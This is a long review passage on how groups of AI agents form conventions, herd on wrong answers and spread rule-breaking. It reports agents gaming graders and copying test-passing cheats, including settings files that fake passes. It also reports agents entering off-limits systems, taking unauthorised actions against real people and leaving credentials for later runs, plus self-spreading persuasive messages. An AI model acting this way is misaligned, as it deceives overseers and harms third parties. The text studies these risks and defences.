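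The agents on the board were not a random sample. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a researcher at the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. Agents that would have objected may never have found it. This makes the 90% participation rate less surprising and could explain why none of them tried to report the attack. Anderson also suggests that their peers' example may have helped agents justify what they were already doing.

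These explanations are compatible. Impossible tasks could have led agents to search the cache, while training made it natural to write to whoever else was there. Because of selection, the group began with a tendency to cheat, so its behaviour is a poor measure of how much peers can influence an agent to misbehave. To measure that, researchers would need to take agents that were already looking for a way to cheat and show the board to only some of them.

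### How reliable is the account?

The METR team spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They could read only a small part themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR warns that these agents may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was, and that it cannot rule out deliberate deception.

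The investigators could not run the internal research model to test their explanations. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased the rest. METR also says it was conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but it stands by its conclusions. Its records seem fairly complete for the main board, since it estimates that they cover a little over 90% of the activity there between 7 and 13 July.

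The investigation does not show how the group would have developed, because a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR does not know why they stopped. The agents had not found a general way around the grader by the end of the period METR studied.

### Traces left for later runs

Agents can use each other's traces without running at the same time. On 19 July, OpenAI agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the cache and used it to regain access to systems that were meant to be off limits.

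Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found agents coordinating across separate runs in its own cybersecurity tests. The agents had access to the open internet, with some safety filters switched off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, AISI said that an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

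iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in one run, a Mythos 5 agent deliberately posted its own account's login details on the code-sharing site GitHub, where agents in other runs of the test could find them. It later left those agents written instructions for how to coordinate. Anderson adds that Mythos 5 agents coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Unlike the agents that saved C_A and C_B, this one clearly wrote for other agents to read. The case also shows that such behaviour is not limited to OpenAI's models. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models to work with subagents too, but this is unconfirmed.

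Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend treating any shared storage as a communication channel. Operators should give each agent its own storage unless they want agents to share, and should record who wrote each entry. A company can do this with its own caches and file stores, but not with a public website where any agent with internet access can leave a note.

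## How do groups of agents settle on one convention?

The agents on OpenAI's message board could have used other words for HOLD and VETO, as long as they all used the same ones. A convention is one of several equally good choices, which each member of a group makes because the others do. Researchers have tested how language models reach a convention when nobody directs them, using one design in which each agent knows only what its own recent partners chose and another in which it sees what everyone in the group has chosen.

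### The naming game

The first design comes from the naming game. According to *Detection of communities with Naming Game-based methods*, Luc Steels developed the game to test whether a language could organise itself. In a simplified version from 2006, agents meet in random pairs and try to agree on a name for an object. The speaker proposes a random name from its memory, or invents one if its memory is empty. If the listener knows the name, both agents forget all their other names. If not, the listener adds it to its memory.

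With four agents, a game might go like this:

1. Agent 1 speaks to agent 2. It invents "dax", and agent 2 remembers it.
2. Agent 3 speaks to agent 4. It invents "wug", and agent 4 remembers it. Each name now has a 50% chance of winning.
3. Agent 1 says "dax" to agent 3, which now remembers both names. The chance that "dax" wins rises to 69%.
4. Agent 3 happens to pick "dax" when it speaks to agent 2. The names match, so agent 3 forgets "wug". The chance is now 83%.
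5. Agent 1 says "dax" to agent 4, which adds it to "wug". The chance is 97%.
6. Agent 2 says "dax" to agent 4, which forgets "wug". All four agents now use "dax".

"Dax" took the lead only because agent 1 happened to speak at step 3. The lead then made further matches on "dax" more likely, much as an early success with the red lamp favoured one code in the signalling game.

### Language models that meet in pairs

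In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of language models play a game in changing pairs. Both agents in a pair choose at the same time from a fixed list. Each gains 100 points if they match and loses 50 if they do not, with no reward for agreement across the whole group. The prompt shows an agent its last five meetings, including both choices and the points it received, but it describes a two-player game and does not mention the group.

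In groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters, all the agents settled on the same letter by about the 15th population round, except in groups running Llama 2, the oldest of the four models, which took longer. A population round is a unit of time that grows with the group. Groups of 200 agreed in about as many rounds, and groups choosing among all 26 letters also reached agreement.

After its first meeting, a Llama 3.1 agent kept its name 99.4% of the time if the names had matched, and switched to its partner's name 97.3% of the time if they had not. This rule alone would not produce a convention, because two agents that disagreed would swap names, like the agents in the file-format game, and the number using each name would stay the same. Agents with more meetings in memory follow the rule less strictly, which lets one name gain users from the other.

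### Preferences that appear only in groups

If the names are equally good, each should win equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this with just two letters, Q and M. They recorded what agents chose before their first meeting, then ran 40 groups with each model:

| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
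| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

No set of first choices differed significantly from an even split, yet the Llama groups nearly always settled on M. The evidence for Claude is weak, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

The preference appears only once agents have some history, so a test of agents with no history would not find it. A Llama 3.1 agent that has matched on M and then meets a partner choosing Q switches to Q 84% of the time, while an agent that has matched on Q and then meets a partner choosing M switches to M 94% of the time. Such meetings therefore slightly favor M.

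In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how group size affects which convention agents settle on. The agents chose between paired socially loaded words. The researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word for all 1,365 possible memories, then used those probabilities to simulate groups of thousands of agents. Groups sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes reversed it. For example, Llama agents on their own leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The words were only labels in this game, so the results do not reliably indicate what the models would write about the subjects themselves.

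Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 59.9% of groups of three settled on "African", compared with 72.0% of groups of ten, 98.1% of groups of 100 and practically all groups of 1,000. A few chance early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out in a large one, so even a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories determines the outcome. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few combinations never settled; for example, large Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young" kept using both.

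### Following a majority without a reward

In August 2026, several news outlets reported that 1,000 AI agents could agree on one of two meaningless options without anyone telling them to (e.g. Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). The research had first appeared in a 2024 preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024).

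Half the agents start with one option and half with the other. The program repeatedly picks an agent at random and shows it a list of all the others, labeled "all your friends" in the prompt, with the option each one supports. The agent then replies with the option it supports. It has no memory of earlier rounds and does not see its own previous choice. It gets no reward for agreeing with the others, and the prompt contains no instruction to agree.

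In groups of 50 agents with about ten turns each, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached unanimity in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did.

For nine of the ten models, one formula approximately describes how agents respond to the group:

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here P(m) is the probability that the next agent chooses the first option, and m is that option's lead as a share of the group, so a 60–40 split gives m = 0.2. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and De Marzo and colleagues call it the majority force. With that split, an agent chooses the leading option 50% of the time if β is 0, 60% if it is 1, 69% if it is 2 and 83% if it is 4. At β = 1, agents choose the leading option about as often as the group already does, so a small lead does not grow. The lead tends to grow when β is above 1 and shrink when β is below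 1. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with one another.

Unanimity requires a stronger majority force, β. Even when all the others agree, an agent picks the opposite option with probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number is below one only if β is above ½ ln N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

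Most models also follow the majority less strongly when the list is longer, which makes agreement harder in large groups. Together, the two effects give each model a critical group size, beyond which the time needed to reach unanimity grows exponentially. This size is about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. When 150 Llama 3 agents failed to agree, the researchers separated the two camps and let each try again. The camps kept splitting until they were small enough to agree.

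The evidence that groups of 1,000 agents can agree is more limited than headlines suggest. The preprint reports a single GPT-4 Turbo run at that size. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the claim is inferred from the model's measured majority force, which was still well above the threshold.

### Why do agents follow long lists less closely?

De Marzo and colleagues concluded that models' failure to follow a majority comes from the social wording of the prompt and not just from poor counting. To test whether models could tell which option was ahead, they asked them for the most frequent letter in a sequence. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which barely followed majorities, was right 80% of the time with 501 letters and a nearly even split.

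Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues that GPT-4o's majority force falls in larger groups because the model has trouble reading the list. When he added the totals for each option to the prompt, the force no longer fell as the group grew. But it also stayed steady when he asked GPT-4o only which option was more common. Together, the tests suggest that GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list when asked to, but does so less reliably when asked only which option it supports.

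Newer models may have no such limit. Itkin found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed the majority almost perfectly at every group size tested. He also reports no limit for DeepSeek's chat model, whose majority force (β) stayed at about 1.9, but his criterion is only that β stays above 1. A force of 1.9 can sustain a large majority in a group of any size, but it is below the threshold for unanimity in groups of more than about 45 members.

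### Private memory or a view of the whole group

Larger groups find it harder to agree in De Marzo's design, but they take hardly any longer to agree in the naming game. One likely reason is that each agent in De Marzo's design has to read a list with an entry for every other agent, while an agent's prompt in the naming game contains at most five past meetings, however large the group is.

Agents therefore do not need to see the whole group, or even know that there is one, to form a convention. They also do not need a reward if they can see what the majority has chosen. The naming game combines memory, rewards and a restricted view, so it is harder to tell how much each feature contributes. In Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo says he would expect goals or rewards to make agreement easier. A fairer comparison would add rewards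 to his design, or remove them from the naming game, and change nothing else.

### How many holdouts can overturn a convention?

Once a group has a convention, an agent that departs from it usually loses points. A committed minority can still change the convention by using the same alternative name in every meeting, whatever the result. The share of the group needed was 10% to 40% in theoretical models and about 25% in experiments with people.

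Flint Ashery and colleagues started with groups in which every memory contained only the existing convention, then looked for the smallest number of committed agents that could replace it:

| Model | Group size | Needed to replace M | Needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

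The share of committed agents needed to replace a convention ranges from zero to two-thirds, so a minority is not always enough. For the Llama models, the preference that made groups settle on M also made M harder to replace. Llama 3.1 groups that started by agreeing on Q moved to M without any committed agents. The Llama 3 figures are not strictly comparable with the others, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five and the researchers ran only three trials.

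Agents that see the whole group can also keep a new convention after the agents that imposed it leave. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used the same design with meaningful opinions, so each model had a built-in preference as well as a tendency to follow the majority. They added 35 stubborn agents to 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The 50 agents reversed their preferred position on classifying people by gender and kept the new one after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, because the model's own preference was too strong.

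The paper describes the number of stubborn agents needed as small, but 35 of them made up 41% of the group while they were present. The more important finding is that the pressure can be temporary. None of the other 50 agents remembered it, but each still saw a majority for the new position after it ended.

### Do the models already know what to choose?

A group can agree just because its agents share a favourite name. When all 26 letters were available, for example, groups settled on A, which most agents chose before interacting with any others. Flint Ashery and colleagues therefore tested first choices separately and shuffled the order of the names in every prompt. They also replaced the letters with random six-character strings, keeping only pairs for which agents showed almost no initial preference. Groups still favoured one string over the other, and also did so with two differently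 written prompts.

De Marzo and colleagues used the letters k and z and randomly swapped them between turns so that a preference for either letter would cancel out. Swapping did not work for "yes" and "no" because the models' preference for "yes" was too strong. Prompt wording also affected some models. Llama 3 70B no longer followed the formula with two of the five versions of the prompt.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have read about such games in training. They showed the naming-game prompt to 14 models and asked what it reminded them of. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice was best. Fewer correctly predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that the simulation makes agreement trivial, because its code narrows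 an agent's list of names to the last one that matched.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue that the narrowing is a standard part of the game and treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why groups favour one. They also asked models whether they were facing one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. An agent that believed this and stuck to its first successful name would make agreement across the group harder, since different pairs start with different names.

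Agents probably repeat a name that worked partly because they know about coordination games. That knowledge does not explain why Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q when everyone was already using it, since the textbook advice is to keep it. The preference for M may still come from training, even though it appears only when an agent has a history to respond to.

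## When does seeing others' work spread errors and rule-breaking?

In the naming game, no name is better than another, so copying does no harm. But when only one answer is right, agents that learn from each other's choices can all end up wrong, even if each reasons well.

### How careful agents can agree on a wrong answer

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer the first one's tip, which cancels out her own, so she goes by the 51% and chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces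 the same decision. All 100 end up at A, although the tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes informational cascades, which begin when an agent's best choice no longer depends on its own information. Suppose agents choose in turn between answers A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Each agent has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

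1. The first agent follows its signal, so its choice reveals the signal.
2. The second agent makes the same choice if its signal agrees. If not, the two signals cancel out, and we can assume that it follows its own. Its choice therefore reveals its signal too.
3. Suppose both chose A. A third agent with a signal for B knows of two signals for A and one for B. One of each cancels out, which leaves a single signal for A, so A is 70% likely to be right. The third agent chooses A whatever its own signal.
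4. The fourth agent learns nothing from the third agent's choice, so it is in the same position and also chooses A. So does everyone after it.

The first two agents are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise, with probability 0.42, they disagree, their signals cancel out, and the third agent starts afresh. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten agents is therefore only 0.42⁵, or 1.3%. The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 15.5%. It rises to 24.7% if agents with evenly balanced evidence toss a coin, as in the version by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

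Copying still beats deciding alone, which gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. But the agents that join a cascade add nothing to what the group knows. If 101 agents voted independently on their own signals, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that agents would eventually settle on the right answer if they could see each other's signals as well as their choices. A cascade is also easy to break, because it depends on only two signals, however many agents have joined. One more public signal for B would be enough for the next agent with a B signal to choose B.

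These figures are for agents that make mistakes independently. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so two matching choices are weaker evidence than the third agent takes them to be. In the extreme case, where all the signals are right or wrong together, the group is wrong 30% of the time, the same as a single agent.

### Do language models follow others too readily?

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, an experiment on how people choose unfamiliar songs. The researchers gave agents the titles of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four, read the lyrics and recommended the ones it liked. Some populations also saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and in some of these the most recommended songs came first in the list. The researchers ran 17 separate populations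 with each of 13 models.

Once agents could see the counts, different populations of the same model made different songs popular. In 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to agents that saw no counts did. This held for all 13 when the songs were also listed in order of popularity. When agents saw only the counts, their recommendations moved about nine times as far from independent judgement as people's had in Music Lab, and about four times as far when the songs were also ranked. Agents' later choices were also less likely than people's to correct early mistakes. These comparisons with people are rough because the models read lyrics while people heard music.

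More capable models were less easily influenced, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite for agents that assess applications. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while large ones agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. Agreement alone is hard to interpret, because large models might have reached the same judgement separately. The music experiment measures influence more directly by comparing agents that saw the counts with agents that did not.

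### Whom should an agent believe?

In the cascade model, agents could avoid the wrong answer by sharing what they know. Anthropic tested whether language models do this when they are free to talk. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, but facts known only to individual agents should have shown that the other was better. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of people fail in a similar way when members don't mention what only they know, or drop it once the others seem to agree.

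In another test, agents did worse if they trusted others too much. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, and relied on four scouts for information. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. At higher lying rates, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

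A model that was more suspicious of everyone would do better against the liar but worse in the group discussions, where the agent with the decisive fact may also be the only one who disagrees. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can apparently get better at judging which lone dissenter to believe.

### One faulty test

Every agent in these experiments except the lying scout was trying to choose well. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents also copy each other's reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

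Each agent received a programming problem and a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong value, so correct code failed that test. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing special code for test inputs, and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong value for that test's input.

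Vaid ran 17 experiments, fixing the design, predictions and analysis of each in advance. They involved 20,111 agents on six commercial models, though most ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. That total counts an agent once for each round it worked, so 2,292 agents in large networks account for 9,167 of the 20,111.

When working alone, 7% of Luna agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of the code each member had submitted in the previous round. Code was labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. The increase came from one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw cheating code labeled "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

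The gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because teammates are likely to cheat on the same problems even without seeing each other's work. Other experiments avoided this confound by planting a cheat in the record. With one accepted cheat in view, Luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

Most Luna agents still copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and decided what to accept. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

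Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never copied. When they could see a cheat that had been accepted, all 84 of its agents reported the faulty test.

Cheating also carried over to new work. Vaid gave Luna agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record both times. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. The model's weights never changed, so the carryover seems to have depended mostly on having the earlier conversation in context.

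### Permission, method or conformity?

An accepted cheat could influence an agent in three ways. The label may suggest that cheating is allowed. The code demonstrates a method of passing a test that correct code fails. And an agent may simply want to do what its teammates do. Several of Vaid's experiments with Luna separate the first two:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No cheat, and no statement about what is accepted | 6% |
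| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted, but no cheat | 44% |
| A cheat, with no label and no such statement | 64% |
| A cheat labelled "accepted", with a line reversing the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat labelled "accepted" | 96% |

The figures come from different experiments, so the small gap between 64% and 68% means little. The large gaps show that either permission or a demonstrated method alone can lead agents to cheat, and that nearly every agent cheats when it has both.

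Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Weakening the label's authority with a note that the test was faulty also reduced copying, from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but only from 95% to 81% for Luna. Vaid also looked for signs of permission in the activations of a small open model, on a scale where 0 represents an agent working alone and 1 represents an agent told it may cheat. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that agents treat acceptance as permission.

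Conformity explains the least, because agents cheated even when most of their teammates had been honest. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat and five honest submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated. In another experiment, agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test had no cheat to copy, but they could see that honest work would not pass. Of these agents, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

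Having teammates increased copying somewhat. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 did when the record attributed the same code to their own earlier attempt. Seeing three accepted cheats instead of one raised Terra's rate from 58% to 68%. These effects are much smaller than that of the first accepted cheat. A message from the cheater recommending its approach to the team made no difference.

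### When does a cheat keep spreading?

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. In each network, one planted agent cheated every round and 64 planted agents stayed honest. On one problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat appeared, and 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

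On the networks' other problem, nobody else cheated in 3,055 submissions, even though the planted cheater was active there too. Seeing an agent cheat therefore doesn't always lead others to cheat, and two problems are too few to tell which result is more typical.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out when a cheat should spread or die out in a chain where each agent learns from k passing solutions by the agent before it. Let x be the share of those solutions that are cheats, θ the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one, and u the chance that it solves the task honestly after seeing none. If x is small, the chance of seeing a cheat is about kx, so the agent produces cheats at a rate of about kxθ and honest solutions at a rate of about u. The share of cheats among its passing solutions is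 then about x × kθ/u, so cheating should spread if kθ is greater than u and die out if it is smaller.

Cheating grows if kθ/u is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. With five examples and θ at 10%, an agent that solves 80% of tasks honestly has a ratio of 0.63, so cheats become rarer. An agent that solves 25% has a ratio of 2, so cheats double at each step. The experiments broadly fit this pattern. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the agent that started it had left, and in one set of Gemini 3.1 Pro chains it increased. The comments defending the cheat also became more frequent and more persuasive.

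The number of contacts may also matter in a network. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of their contacts had shared it. An agent almost never shared if 2 of its 10 contacts had, but did so far more often if 20 of 100 had. If cheating works the same way, an agent that sees many others' work could be more likely to cheat than one that sees only a few, even when the proportion of cheats is the same.

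### Which models copy?

Hu and colleagues found almost the reverse of Vaid's ranking of models. They trained small models until they learned to cheat on coding tests, then showed the small models' solutions to other models as examples from different tasks. The most successful cheat was a settings file that made failed tests appear as passes. After seeing ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

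The form of the cheat mattered as much as the model. When the examples instead ended the program early with a signal of success, Opus 4.7's cheating rate was only 19%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a settings file looks like a normal part of a test setup, while a command to stop has no obvious place in a solution. Measuring only first attempts can also make a model look safer than it is. When GPT-5.5 failed a task and received the error messages, it then cheated in 25% of cases.

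Opus 5.5 may copy less than earlier Claude models because its training differed, or because Vaid's instructions gave it an honest alternative by asking for a report. Together, the two studies give no reason to think that one company's models are generally immune to copying.

### Do warnings and reviews help?

In Vaid's experiments, an honest agent could post a chat warning that named the faulty test and repeated the rule. When the cheat had no label, the warning cut the number of Luna agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In the experiment with one cheater among six teammates, the number fell from 61 of 80 to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two. After three rounds in the networks, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

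The same warning was much weaker once the cheat had been accepted, and 82% of agents cheated despite it. When an honest agent left an objection in the record, above its own code, almost as many agents still copied an accepted cheat (78 of 84, compared with 81 without the objection). Vaid therefore recommends warning the team before the system accepts the work, and having the system accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

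Teams can also review code before it leaves the team. Hu and colleagues found that asking agents to check their own work reduced cheating in every model tested, though most models still cheated sometimes. Separate reviewers blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of these reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the tests, so a false pass can mislead the reviewer as well as the next programmer.

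Warnings have worked best against ideas that spread by persuasion. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and refine messages to make agents adopt an idea and pass it on. They planted the message in one member of a team of six coding agents. A call for AI to dominate people persuaded agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but none running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily.

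The researchers also had agents meet in pairs and lose their memory after each meeting, so a message lasted only if agents wrote it into their files. Several messages survived ten meetings, including some that told agents to run an unknown program. But a short paragraph in an agent's starting instructions, warning of "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves", stopped nearly all of them. The warning still worked when the researchers refined new messages to overcome it, and some warned agents persuaded others to delete the message. Having a task to do also slowed the spread, mainly because agents became absorbed in the task and forgot to pass the message on.

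The warning's timing probably doesn't fully explain this success, because every agent in Vaid's study also had a rule against cheating in its instructions from the start. Agents had more reason to copy a cheat, which was the only way to pass, than to adopt a strange idea, which didn't help with their own task. The warning against mind viruses also described how the danger would arrive, as did Vaid's chat messages, which named the faulty test.

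## Does seeing each other make agents better at joint work?

Agents that see each other's work can copy a cheat, but they can also reuse a teammate's tools and findings. They can divide a job without duplicating work, and notice that their work conflicts before they build further on it. But they spend time reading and writing messages, and agents that share files can overwrite each other's work.

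The risk that agents will clash by picking the same file rises quickly with the number of agents. Cho and Lee (2026) calculate in *AgentRoom* that two agents choosing at random among five files have a 20% chance of a clash. By the same formula, the chance of at least one clash is 52% for three agents and 81% for four. Agents with the same task probably clash more often than this, because they tend to make similar choices.

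### Searching for flaws together

Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws. They had identical instructions and reviewed each other's findings on a forum, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 per million. Independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 3.2 per million.

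Much of this difference came from where the agents looked. The independent agents had to concentrate on each project's core directories, while the group could search anywhere and found about half of its flaws elsewhere. The group found about 5 flaws per million tokens in the core directories, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. The comparison is rough because the group's token count still includes tokens spent outside those directories.

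Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results. Anthropic calls the two methods complementary because the group went wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, while the independent agents searched where they had been sent. But the group found 254 flaws that the independent agents missed, and it missed only nine of the 21 they found.

Agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped. The experiment cannot show how much the forum contributed, because the group also ran for longer and chose where to search. A fairer comparison would give 45 agents the same freedom but no forum.

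Agents that can talk to each other may still not divide the work. When Anthropic asked another group to each create something impressive, over half the agents chose to build either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by simulating light, or a compiler, which translates programs into a form that computers can run. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

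### Building one program

The parts of a large program depend on each other much more than searches for security flaws do, since an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil anyone else's search. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, using a forum and a shared code repository. To change the main version, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that someone then had to merge.

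As groups grew, they merged a smaller share of these requests. The drop was steepest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents on these two models opened 876 and 980 requests but closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and agents then abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their requests, mainly because they hardly worked together. A typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

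All the games were bad, with confusing controls and a pace unsuited to human players. Giving agents set roles, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. A high merge rate therefore shows that agents avoided blocking each other, but not that they made a good game.

### Can two agents match one?

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. Each agent added a different feature to its own copy of the same program. It could exchange messages with its partner but could not see its partner's task or code. Software then merged their changes and tested both features. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that wrote both features. On a set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

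Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. They reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly improve success. Agents could agree on which lines each would edit without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, they divided the lines successfully but never discussed the values their features should use.

The researchers reviewed 50 failures by hand. In 42%, the largest group, an agent had clearly explained its plan, but its partner did not use this information and carried on as if that work were not happening. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and its partner could not check this without seeing the code. The other 26% came from poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

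Newer systems score much higher, partly because the test has changed. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken, so the original scores may have been too low for both pairs and single agents. Its system turns lessons from earlier conflicts into rules that software enforces, such as requiring a review before an agent changes a shared interface. Pairs using it passed 371 of the remaining 469 tasks, or 79.1%.

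In a smaller comparison that kept the model the same, a pair with enforced rules passed 28 of 47 tasks and a single agent passed 26. That difference is too small to show that two agents are better than one, but the benchmark's official system for pairs had done worse than a single agent.

### What do agents need to see?

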